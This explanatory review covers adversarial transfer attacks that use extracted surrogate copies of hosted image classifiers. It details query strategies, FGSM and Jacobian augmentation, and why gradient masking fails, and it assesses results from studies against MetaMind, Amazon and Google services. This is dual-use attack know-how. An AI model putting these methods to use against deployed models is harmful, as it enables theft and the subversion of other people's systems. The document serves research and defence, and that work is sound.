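# Adversarial attacks that transfer from a stolen copy of a model to the original

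## How an attack passes from a copy to the original

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, such as a faint pattern of noise over a photograph. The standard methods for finding such inputs need the model's parameters, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually keep private. Their customers have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read answers, whereas white-box access includes the parameters as well.

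Model extraction is a way around the restriction. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce them. The original is the target model and the copy is an extracted surrogate, which papers also call a substitute, stolen, imitation or distilled model. Because the attacker has the copy's parameters, they can use the standard methods to craft adversarial examples on it, then send those examples to the target. An attack crafted on one model and used on another is called a transfer attack.

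In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two motives for extraction. A thief wants the model itself without paying for the data and training. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to prepare something else, such as adversarial examples. Reconnaissance is useful only if attacks found on the copy also work on the target, and it requires stealing the model only if a freely available one would not work as well.

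### Three stages

The attacker first queries the target and trains the copy on its answers. How much each answer reveals depends on the service. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels, from the name of the most likely class, through confidence scores for one, several or all classes, to the logits, the raw numbers that a network turns into probabilities. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes the lowest level, where the attacker sees only labels, and also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture and has no large training set. Even that attacker knows whether the target takes images or text and what sort of answer it gives, which is enough to choose a suitable design for the copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who query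 in rounds, using early answers to choose more informative later queries, and so need fewer of them.

The attacker next searches for adversarial examples on the copy, to which they have white-box access. The search can run for thousands of steps without querying the target, so the target's owner does not see it. At this stage, the attacker can check whether an altered input fools the copy, but not whether it fools the target.

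In the last stage, the attacker sends the altered inputs to the target, again with only black-box access. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder. An attacker who uses a public surrogate (a freely available model not trained on the target's answers) skips the first stage and carries out the other two unchanged.

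### The one-step gradient attack

A model's loss L is a number that measures how badly its answer to an input x fits the correct label. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. A gradient attack does the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, has one entry for each pixel (or other input feature), and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The simplest attack takes a single step:

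x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The "fast gradient sign method" moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the method and reported that one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after this change (reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019).

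*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses a linear model, whose output is the weighted sum w·x, to explain why the attack uses the sign of the gradient and why such small steps suffice. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the output changes most when η = ε·sign(w), and it then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels. An image has thousands of pixels, so negligible changes to each one can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times with a smaller ε and recompute the gradient each time.

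### Why the same change fools a second model

Write δ for a perturbation found on the copy. For a small δ, the target's loss changes by approximately

∇L_target · δ

This is the first-order approximation, which treats the target's loss as a flat slope near x. It contains nothing about the copy except δ itself. If the attacker limits the total (Euclidean) length of the perturbation to ε, the best δ on the copy points along the copy's own gradient, and the rise in the target's loss comes to

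ε · ‖∇L_target‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With white-box access to the target the attacker would get ε·‖∇L_target‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer: at a cosine of 0.3, the copy's perturbation raises the target's loss by 30% of what was possible. For the sign attack the corresponding fraction depends on which signs agree. Suppose the copy has the right sign on pixels that carry 70% of the target's total gradient and the wrong sign on the other 30%; the fraction is then 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

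Even a low cosine between the copy's gradient and the original's is much better than chance. In a space of 784 dimensions, the size of a small image of a handwritten digit, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 with any given gradient, and its sign is wrong half the time. Random noise therefore has very little effect, while a change of the same length along a copy's roughly correct gradient has about ten times as much.

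*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the cosine formula and uses it to explain transfer through three factors. The size of the target's gradient sets the attack's maximum effect, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The alignment of the two gradients determines how close the attack comes to that maximum. The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data. When the loss varies a lot, the attack tends to exploit a peculiarity of that surrogate that other models don't share.

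They define complexity as a model's capacity to fit its training data. Regularisation, a penalty during training that favours smoother functions, reduces it. Simpler targets have smaller gradients and are harder to attack, while simpler surrogates have a more stable loss and, on their account, give better attacks. To test this, they trained six kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests, to tell handwritten eights from nines. Each kind had a simple and a complex version of similar accuracy. The target and surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits each. Simpler surrogates transferred better on average, and the difference was statistically significant for each kind of model they tested. Gradient alignment correlated with how similar the perturbations were and with how much of the white-box damage the transfer attack achieved.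 Experiments on Android malware detection gave broadly similar results.

Papernot and colleagues had already reported that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's, but Demontis and colleagues did not use extracted copies as surrogates. They trained their surrogates without querying the target, even for labels, and surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data did about as well. Two models that learn the same task from similar data end up with partly aligned gradients anyway. Extraction can only help if training on the target's answers aligns the gradients further, and the theory does not quantify that effect.

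### What later work confirmed and corrected

Later evidence supports the role of gradient alignment. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogate image classifiers in many different ways, generated attacks on each one, and tested those attacks on several targets. Gradient similarity between surrogate and target correlated with attack success at 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target, dataset and perturbation size. The surrogate's accuracy hardly correlated with success (−0.26 to 0.29), but all the surrogates were reasonably accurate by design, which left little room for accuracy to show an effect.

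Zhang and colleagues qualify the simplicity explanation, arguing that smoothness alone does not determine how well attacks transfer. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set, makes a model smoother. Small amounts produced better surrogates, but large amounts produced worse ones because their gradients drifted away from those of ordinary models while the extra smoothness brought no further benefit. On the CIFAR-10 image set, one training method produced less smooth models than a rival method, yet its attacks transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On a second image set, the rival method's attacks transferred better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothness and gradient alignment trade off, and that together they account for roughly 70 to 90% of the variation in success.

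They attribute the loss of alignment to training on data that differ from the target's. If they are right, this is a particular problem for extraction, because an attacker without natural data must query the target with synthetic inputs and train the copy on them.

The first-order formula can also become less accurate as the perturbation grows, because its error can grow with the square of the perturbation's size, in proportion to how sharply the loss curves, while the gain grows only in proportion to the size. The measurements fit this. For one target, as the permitted change per pixel rose from 4 to 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, the correlation of success with gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76, and the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear picture itself, because it found that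 networks are markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This counts against linearity as the explanation of why adversarial examples exist, but less against alignment as a predictor of transfer, since the evidence for alignment is a measured correlation that does not depend on the approximation being exact.

More recent papers refine the framework. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) splits the risk to the target into the attack's strength on the surrogates and a gap due to the difference between surrogates and target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, divides a surrogate's gradient into a component shared with other models and a component specific to the surrogate,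 which lies mostly in fine, high-frequency detail. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer more widely than attacks made on ordinary ones because their perturbations affect general features, and it recommends such surrogates when the target is unknown. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) still lists gradient similarity and smoothness first among the explanations for transfer.

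Attacks on inputs can transfer from a copy to the target even if the two models work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that give identical outputs on every input, but whose internal representations are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input affects both networks' outputs equally, so attacks on inputs transfer perfectly. An attack that alters the internal representation of one network generally fails on the other, because the same change has a different effect on the rotated representation. This helps an extraction attacker, whose queries reveal the target's outputs but little about its internals. However, perfect transfer requires the two networks to match on every input, including the altered ones, and copies trained on the target's answers fall well short of that.

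### Success rate, fidelity and uplift

The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that achieve the attacker's aim on a given model. Only the rate on the target measures transfer, and it can be low even when the rate on the copy is high. Papers differ in what they count. Demontis and colleagues report the target's error on the attacked digits, which includes mistakes it would have made without any attack. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires both models to classify the original input correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

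Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the target. It differs from accuracy because a faithful copy repeats the target's mistakes. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on small pictures of clothing, where the attacker had the target's exact training images, the surrogate agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 67.1% of adversarial ones. Fidelity measured on ordinary data therefore overstates how closely the two models match on adversarial inputs. Agreement on labels also doesn't guarantee aligned gradients, and in some experiments a more faithful copy gives weaker attacks.

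Uplift is the success rate on the target of attacks made with the extracted surrogate, minus the success rate under a stated baseline, in percentage points. It depends on which baseline is used, and there are three reasonable choices.

Testing the target with random noise of the same size, or with the attack input before it is adapted to a model, measures how often the target fails without any optimisation. Measuring uplift from this baseline attributes the attack method's entire effect to the theft, including whatever the method would have achieved using any similar model instead of the stolen copy.

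Researchers can measure how much the target's answers help an attack by running the same attack from a public surrogate, which is trained without those answers, and comparing the success rates. A poor public surrogate can make extraction look far more valuable than it is. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate against one target from 19.5% to 98.6% by changing how they trained the surrogate. They used the same attack and perturbation size throughout and never queried the target.

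Comparing extraction with a direct attack on the target that uses the same number of queries shows whether extraction was a good use of them. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the target's gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the scores change. Doing this pixel by pixel for a 784-pixel image takes 785 queries. Other methods need fewer, but the attacker must query the target again for every new input, whereas a copy only has to be extracted once. Extraction therefore compares better the more inputs the attacker wants to alter.

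The measured uplift depends on the choice of baseline. In an invented example, an attacker has 1,000 inputs. With random noise added, 200 (20%) fool the target, compared with 300 (30%) using perturbations from a public surrogate and 380 (38%) using perturbations from an extracted surrogate. The extracted surrogate's uplift is 18 percentage points over noise and 8 over the public surrogate, so an attacker could gain more than half of the 18 points without stealing a model. If a direct attack with the same query budget also reached 38%, the uplift over that baseline would be zero. The number of inputs matters too. If the two surrogates were tested on independent samples of 1,000 inputs each, the 8-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With 100 inputs in each sample, the margin would be about 13 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

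## The first demonstration against hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues circulated their attack in 2016 and published it in 2017. They describe it as the first practical demonstration that an attacker could control a remotely hosted neural network without inside knowledge. Earlier transfer attacks had relied on a surrogate that the attacker trained on their own large labelled dataset.

### Growing a training set from 100 images

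An attacker cannot query every possible input, since a 784-pixel image would have 2^784 versions even if each pixel could only be black or white. Papernot and colleagues tried querying with random noise, but copies trained on the answers failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's normal inputs. So they started from a small "seed set", such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and enlarged it in rounds.

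In each round the attacker asks the target to label every new image and trains the copy from scratch on everything labelled so far. The attacker then works out, for each image x, how the copy's score for the label O(x) that the target assigned would change with each pixel. The matrix of such derivatives for all classes and all pixels is the Jacobian, J, and the attacker needs only the row for the assigned label. Each image then yields one new image:

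x_new = x + λ·sign(J(x)[O(x)])

The step size λ was 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. This "Jacobian-based augmentation" resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the new images don't have to fool any model. They lie in directions where the copy's output changes quickly, and Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the attacker needs more of the target's labels there to learn the target's boundaries between classes.

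Every round doubles the set, so a seed set of 100 images requires 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Repeated steps in one direction push pixels past pure black or white, so the attacker can reverse the sign of λ every few rounds. In a local test, this raised a copy's fidelity from 78.01% to 89.28%. The attacker can also stop the doubling after three rounds and extend only 400 randomly chosen images in each later round, which reduces the total for six rounds to 2,000 queries.

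### Results on three services

MetaMind was an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. After 36 hours they had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which they could query but not inspect. They started their own copy of it with 150 images from the MNIST test set, and after six rounds the copy reached 81.20% accuracy. They then altered the 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, and MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of them wrong.

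The seed images came from the same collection as the target's training data, which might have helped the attack. To check, the team drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and started again from those. The new copy was much less accurate, at 67.00%, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. The paper reports 6,400 queries, which fits six doublings of the 100 trackpad digits, whereas six doublings of the 150 original seed images would come to 9,600.

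Amazon and Google offered similar services that chose the type of model automatically. For these the team used 100 MNIST seed images and the same ε, and tried two kinds of copy: a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model that scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. The targets misclassified the following shares of the 10,000 altered images:

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network copy | Amazon, logistic-regression copy | Google, neural-network copy | Google, logistic-regression copy |
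|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (both refinements) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The paper's headline figures, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from the version of the attack that used the fewest queries. More queries improved the neural-network copies considerably but made little difference to the logistic-regression copy of Amazon's model.

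The perturbation was large. At ε = 0.3, a pixel's brightness can change by 30% of the range from black to white, or about 77 steps on a 255-step scale, compared with the 4 to 16 steps that Zhang and colleagues allowed. Papernot and colleagues say that people can still recognise the digits. Smaller changes succeeded much less often. On a digit classifier that the team trained locally, the success rate was 85.22% at ε = 0.5 and 22.35% at ε = 0.25. The attacks were also untargeted. As ε grew, MetaMind's classifier labelled most altered digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the original digit.

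### The limits of self-made targets

Papernot and colleagues attacked only the three models they had created in their own accounts, and they told the three companies what they had found. The experiments were still partly blind, because the team could not see or adjust the models that the services produced. But the researchers had chosen the task and supplied the training data, so they knew what the targets had learned from.

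The task was also easy, with small grey images and ten classes. The team used seed sets of 500 or 1,000 images to attack a locally trained classifier of German traffic signs, which had 43 classes and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Six doublings bring those sets to 32,000 or 64,000 queries. At ε = 0.3 the success rate was between 64.24% and 69.03%, lower than on any of the hosted digit classifiers. So 800 queries are unlikely to be enough against a company's own image classifier, with thousands of categories and years of accumulated data.

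At least one target was easy to attack. According to Amazon's documentation, its service trained a logistic regression, and Papernot and colleagues accept an earlier argument that such shallow models cannot learn to resist adversarial examples. They did not find out what kind of model Google used.

### How much the queries contributed

For the hosted models, Papernot and colleagues compare the attack only with the error rate on unaltered images, which was about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google. The attack raised the error rate by roughly 79 percentage points for MetaMind, 88 for Amazon and 81 for Google. Unaltered images are a weak form of the no-optimisation baseline. The researchers did not test random noise of the same size, and noise at ε = 0.3 might have caused some errors by itself. They also did not test a surrogate trained without the target's answers, or a direct attack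 with the same number of queries.

In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) divided MNIST training images into five separate sets of 10,000. On each set they trained one model of each type, including logistic regressions and neural networks. They used each model to attack the others of its type without querying them. At ε = 0.3, more than 94% of attacks transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% between neural networks.

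Amazon's model was a logistic regression. An attacker who guessed this and had 10,000 labelled digits could have expected a success rate of about 94% without querying the model, so extraction would have added around 2 points. A wrong guess might not have lowered the success rate much. With slightly smaller perturbations, attacks made on a logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time.

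The queries may have mattered more for MetaMind's model, which was a neural network. The gap between its 84.24% and the worst local pair's 49% is about 35 points. This is only a rough upper estimate of the queries' effect, because the local networks had less training data and probably a different design.

Querying the target clearly reduced the attacker's need for labelled data, which is the advantage Papernot and colleagues claimed for their method. The models in the companion paper were each trained on 10,000 labelled digits, while the extraction attacker started with 100 images and had the target label them. This advantage matters little for handwritten digits, since anyone can download 60,000 labelled ones, but it could matter a lot in a field where labelled examples are scarce.

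### Why hiding the gradients fails

A model's owner might try to stop gradient attacks by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, which Papernot and colleagues call "gradient masking". One example is defensive distillation, in which the owner trains a second network on the first one's probabilities so that the second network's output hardly changes close to the training images. The team trained three digit classifiers this way, at different strengths. The defence held when they used white-box access to apply the fast gradient sign method directly to the classifiers, but attacks they crafted on an extracted copy succeeded at every strength.

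Gradient masking flattens only the area around the original image. The boundary between a 3 and an 8 is still there a little further out, and a large enough step in the right direction will cross it. The first-order formula for transfer seems to predict that a target with almost no gradient would be hard to attack from any surrogate, but the formula describes only the slope at the original image.

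The copy supplies that direction. The attacker trains it on the target's labels at many points, and those labels change at the target's boundaries. Nothing in this training makes the copy reproduce the flat areas, so its gradients point towards the boundaries. The owner can't withhold the labels, because customers use the service to get them.

Adversarial training produced a more mixed result, which helps to separate masking from real robustness. The team trained local digit classifiers on adversarial examples of a given size and then attacked them in two ways:

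| ε in training | ε in attack | White-box attack on the target | Transfer from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With training at ε = 0.15, attacks computed on the copy worked better than attacks computed from the target's own parameters. This would not be expected if the target's gradients were a reliable guide to its weaknesses, so Papernot and colleagues count this case as masking too. However, the white-box attack took only one step, and a stronger one might have got past the masking without a copy. With training at ε = 0.3, the transfer attack almost stopped working at the same perturbation size, because the model now classified images correctly over the whole distance that the attacker could move them. Papernot and colleagues conclude that defenders should aim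 for robustness to perturbations of a realistic size, not just tiny ones.

The team also tried a rough version of this defence on Google's service by adding adversarial images to the data they uploaded, but it failed. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues report that adversarial images made with a fresh copy fooled the retrained model 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six. This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because the method requires generating new adversarial examples at every training step and the service did not allow that.

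### Do the copy's gradients match the target's?

In an appendix, Papernot and colleagues test whether gradient agreement could explain their results. They needed the target's gradients for this, so they used a digit classifier of their own. For each pixel they recorded p, how often the copy's gradient was positive across N images; q, how often the target's was; and r, how often both were positive at once. If the two sets of signs were independent, r would be close to p·q. They added up the discrepancies over all pixels in a chi-square statistic:

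χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

The score ranged from 61,403 to 88,813 for nine copies with different architectures, compared with 596 for two sets of random signs. The signs for each copy were therefore not independent of those for the target.

These scores measure the strength of the evidence against independence, though they are easy to misread as correlation coefficients. They did not rank the copies by usefulness. The copy with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate of the nine (75.74% at ε = 0.4), while the copy with the highest score had a rate of 61.17%.

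The maps of agreement are more informative than the scores. The signs matched most often in the middle of the image, where the strokes of a digit are, and the match improved with more rounds of queries. Copies agreed with the target on fewer pixels when their attacks transferred less well. These results fit the explanation that attacks transfer because the two models' gradients are aligned. But the team did not run the same test on a network trained without the target's answers, so the improvement may mean only that the copy was learning to recognize digits.

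### Later attacks on image classifiers

In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of queries by training the copy to recognise general visual features in unlabelled images before using any of the target's outputs. They then queried the target only about the images on which the copy was least certain.

They extracted copies of four commercial models. They had trained two of these on Microsoft's Azure platform with uploaded data, and the company Clarifai had built the other two for content moderation. For Clarifai's detector of images unsuitable for the workplace, 1,800 queries costing $2.16 produced a copy with 95.1% fidelity, though random guessing would match this two-way classifier half the time. For an Azure model that classified 17 kinds of flower, 1,500 queries produced a copy with 50% fidelity.

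On these services Zhao and colleagues measured only fidelity. Their best-known attack result, a success rate of 82.70% at ε = 0.06 after 2,000 queries, came from a test on a local classifier trained on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker had the target's own training images. In another local test, where the attacker had only images of other kinds of objects, the rate at the same ε was 32.02%. The target was also different, so the drop can't be attributed to the images alone. They compared their copies with those of other extraction methods but not with a surrogate trained without queries. An attacker who already has the target's training images could probably train a good surrogate that way, since attacks made on Demontis and colleagues' surrogates transferred well with separate data and no queries.

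By 2025 an attacker no longer needed real images. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce 200,000 pictures from class names alone, then trained a copy on them. The copy reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before they had sent the target any queries. They then refined it with 150,000 queries to a locally trained target and attacked at ε = 8/255, roughly a tenth of the perturbation that Papernot and colleagues used. The best untargeted attack succeeded 70.79% of the time when the target returned only labels and 98.68% when it returned probabilities. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also ran the 2016 method with the same number of queries and only labels, and its untargeted attacks succeeded between 7% and 11% of the time.

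One of their tests suggests that the copy learns something from the target's answers beyond how to do the task. As the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 200,000, the attack's success rate rose from 68.79% to 99.32%, while the copy's accuracy rose by less than four points. Their tables of success rates omit the obvious baseline, which is the copy before any queries.

Other work from 2025 did attack live image services, but using public surrogate models. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows individual successes against Google Cloud Vision, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested 60 images on Baidu's service.

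## When a more faithful copy gives weaker attacks

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found in *PRADA* that the more faithful of two copies of a model can produce much weaker attacks on the original. They trained their own targets on two image sets that Papernot and colleagues had also used, the MNIST digits and the German traffic signs (GTSRB), and made about 100,000 queries for each copy. The targets classified 98% of test digits and 95% of test signs correctly. The attacker knew the target's architecture and started with ten natural images per class (100 digits or 430 signs). Perturbations could be as large as 64/255, a medium size among those that Papernot and colleagues had tried.

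### Attacks compared with random noise

Juuti and colleagues added the random-noise baseline that Papernot and colleagues had left out, though only for digits. They extracted copies with Papernot's method, using 102,400 queries, and compared noise with three attacks crafted on those copies:

| Perturbation | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| One-step gradient attack | 24.4% | 8.3% |
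| Iterative attack | 57.4% | 12.2% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 40.6% | 17.0% |

Momentum means that each step keeps part of the direction of the steps before it. For untargeted attacks, the uplift over noise is about 17 percentage points with one step and 50 with the iterative attack. Both attacks used the same copies, so the extra 33 points came from the better attack method. The noise was slightly larger in total length than the attacks, so the comparison isn't biased against the noise.

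### The traffic-sign result

Juuti and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the queries. Their "random-target" strategy takes images that the target has already labelled and uses the current copy to move each one, in several small steps, towards a different, randomly chosen class. Their "colour" strategy shifts an image's red, green and blue values, each by a separate random amount, so the result looks like the same sign in different light. It doesn't use the copy. They also tested Papernot's strategy and an older one by Tramèr and colleagues, which queries random points and then searches between them for points near the copy's boundaries.

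| Query strategy | Digits: agreement | Digits: targeted success | Signs: agreement | Signs: targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Papernot | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Random-target | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Colour | not tested | not tested | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On traffic signs, the colour strategy produced the most faithful copy, but attacks from the random-target copy succeeded three times as often. Even Papernot's copy, whose agreement with the target was only 16.9%, gave better attacks than the colour copy. Agreement here is an F-score averaged over classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones.

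A separate test that used only labels showed the same pattern. Of the five strategies in that test, the colour strategy had the highest agreement on signs (63.9%) and the lowest targeted success (9.5%). A one-step version of the random-target strategy had agreement 13.5 percentage points lower than Papernot's strategy, but nearly identical targeted success.

The difference appears only in targeted attacks, because untargeted attacks on signs succeeded at least 98% of the time with all five strategies. Copies trained on only five natural images per class (215 queries) reached 91%. Juuti and colleagues don't report how often random noise alone fools the model on signs, so some of these untargeted attacks might have succeeded without a copy.

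The targeted figures also call for caution, because part of the contrast may come from step size. The colour strategy used a step of 25 on the 255-step scale and the random-target strategy used 64, and Juuti and colleagues found that larger steps improved transfer on signs while lowering agreement. They also give no margins of error for the sign results. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences in transfer between two surrogates with the same architecture and training data but different random weights. Still, such random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points.

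None of these experiments used a public surrogate. The closest comparison is a copy trained only on the seed images, which depends very little on the target because a person could label 430 traffic signs by hand. With the best training method, targeted attacks from such a copy succeeded 6.5% of the time on digits and 16.9% on signs. The random-target queries raised those rates by 33 and 68 percentage points. They would probably help less if the surrogate had been trained on a full public dataset.

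### Why agreement doesn't guarantee similar gradients

Agreement measures whether two models give the same labels on the tested inputs, whereas a gradient attack depends on how the models' scores change as the input moves away from those points. An invented example with two features, a and b, shows the difference. Suppose the target answers "yes" whenever a is positive, and that in ordinary inputs a ranges from −1 to 1 while b is always zero.

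One copy outputs "yes" whenever a + 10b is positive. It matches the target on every ordinary input, but its gradient points almost entirely along b, which has no effect on the target. The cosine between the two gradients is therefore only 0.1, and an attack crafted on this copy has a tenth of the effect of a direct attack on the target. Another copy outputs "yes" only when a is above 0.5. It differs from the target on a quarter of ordinary inputs, but its gradient points in the same direction as the target's, so an attack crafted on it is as effective as a direct attack.

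Something similar probably happened with the traffic signs. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, but the colour strategy varies it in only three directions, one for each colour. Training on the target's answers to those queries helps the copy handle differences in lighting, and Juuti and colleagues suggest this is why agreement on test images rose. But those answers contain little information about which changes would turn one sign into another. The random-target strategy queries the target with images changed in just that way, and a targeted attack later makes the same kind of change.

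Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and say an attacker preparing adversarial examples should care about agreement on altered inputs rather than ordinary ones. High agreement on other kinds of input is of little use. For example, Tramèr's strategy produced the highest agreement of all on uniformly random images, but those digit copies agreed with the target on only 6.3% of real test digits, and targeted attacks built on them almost never transferred.

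Jagielski and colleagues also argue that fidelity makes transfer attacks more effective, which seems to contradict the traffic-sign result. Both can be true if the fidelity extends to every input. They came close to this by recovering a network's weights directly instead of training a copy. Their method finds inputs at which a single unit of the network switches on or off, and calculates the weights from the change in the slope of the network's output. For digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, the recovered network agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images, and at 100,000 parameters it disagreed on two.

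The method needed about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. It works only on networks with one hidden layer and requires the raw logits at high precision. By contrast, a copy trained in the ordinary way agreed with its target on only 73.6% of adversarial examples, even when Jagielski and colleagues gave it the target's starting weights and order of training examples.

Misaligned gradients may not be the only reason a better-trained surrogate gives worse attacks. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that transfer and gradient similarity improved at the same point in training. But after transfer peaked and began to fall, gradient similarity often did not decline appreciably.

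### Seed images, probabilities and architecture

Natural images mostly improve agreement rather than attack success. When Juuti and colleagues raised the number of seed images from five to fifty per class and made no synthetic queries, agreement rose by 23 points to 93% on digits and by 29 points to 47% on signs. For signs, this took 2,150 queries and gave the same agreement as the random-target strategy with 430 natural images and about 110,000 synthetic ones. But targeted success was at most 35% with the natural images, compared with 84.8% for the random-target strategy, though the two tests used slightly different iterative attacks. Success on signs also stopped improving after 20 to 30 images per class, perhaps because the set contains many photographs of the same physical sign.

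Probabilities had the opposite effect to natural images, improving the attacks and leaving agreement almost unchanged. With fifty seed images per class, the results were:

| | Labels only | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, targeted success | 16% | 20% |
| Digits, untargeted success | 48% | 65% |
| Signs, targeted success | 25% | 35% |

Agreement rose by no more than three points in any of these tests. A label shows only which side of a boundary an image is on, while probabilities also show how close the image is to each of the other classes. Returning only labels therefore makes transfer attacks harder but does little to prevent a thief from copying the model's ordinary behaviour.

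The training settings mattered too. Papernot's method trains the copy briefly with fixed settings. Juuti and colleagues instead chose the learning rate and training time by cross-validation, testing each combination on seed images held out from training. With the same 100 digits and no synthetic queries, this raised agreement with the original from 40.0% to 82.9%. After 102,400 queries, agreement on digits was about the same for all training settings, but the cross-validated copies gave better attacks. Juuti and colleagues attribute the better attacks to dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the copy relies less on details of its training set.

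To test the effect of architecture, they built five digit classifiers with one to five layers and used each design both as a target and as a copy. A copy with a more complex design than the target usually agreed with it at least as well as a copy with the same design did. But attacks worked best from a copy with the same design in 19 of 20 comparisons, though in two of those the difference was under 1%. Against the one-layer target, untargeted attacks from a one-layer copy succeeded 99.4% of the time, while using a four-layer copy lowered the rate by almost half.

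These results don't fit the theory that simpler surrogates transfer better. A one-layer copy of the five-layer target gave attacks that succeeded about two-thirds less often than those from a five-layer copy. However, Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex models of similar accuracy, and a one-layer copy may be too simple to learn the target's answers.

### A guarantee of transfer and its conditions

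An attacker who wants to alter one particular image doesn't need a copy that is faithful everywhere. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, train a small student network on the target's probabilities for a few images, including the one they want to alter. They attack the student and try the result on the target. If the target doesn't give the same wrong label as the student, they add the failed example and the target's output to the student's training set, retrain the student and attack again.

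They prove that some round of this process will produce an adversarial example that transfers. The theorem has three conditions:

- In every round, the student gives the target's label on every queried image and matches each of its probabilities to within ε/4, for a small number ε.
- The difference between the student's and the target's outputs never changes faster than some fixed rate β as the input moves.
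- In every round, the attack finds an adversarial example for the student within the permitted distance of the original image.

The proof uses the fact that an endless series of failed examples in a bounded region must eventually include two that are very close together. The student has already learned the target's answer for the earlier one. If the distance between them is d, the two models' probabilities at the later one can differ by at most about

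ε/4 + β·d

If this is less than half the gap between the student's two highest probabilities, both models must give the same label. That label is wrong by the third condition, so the attack transfers.

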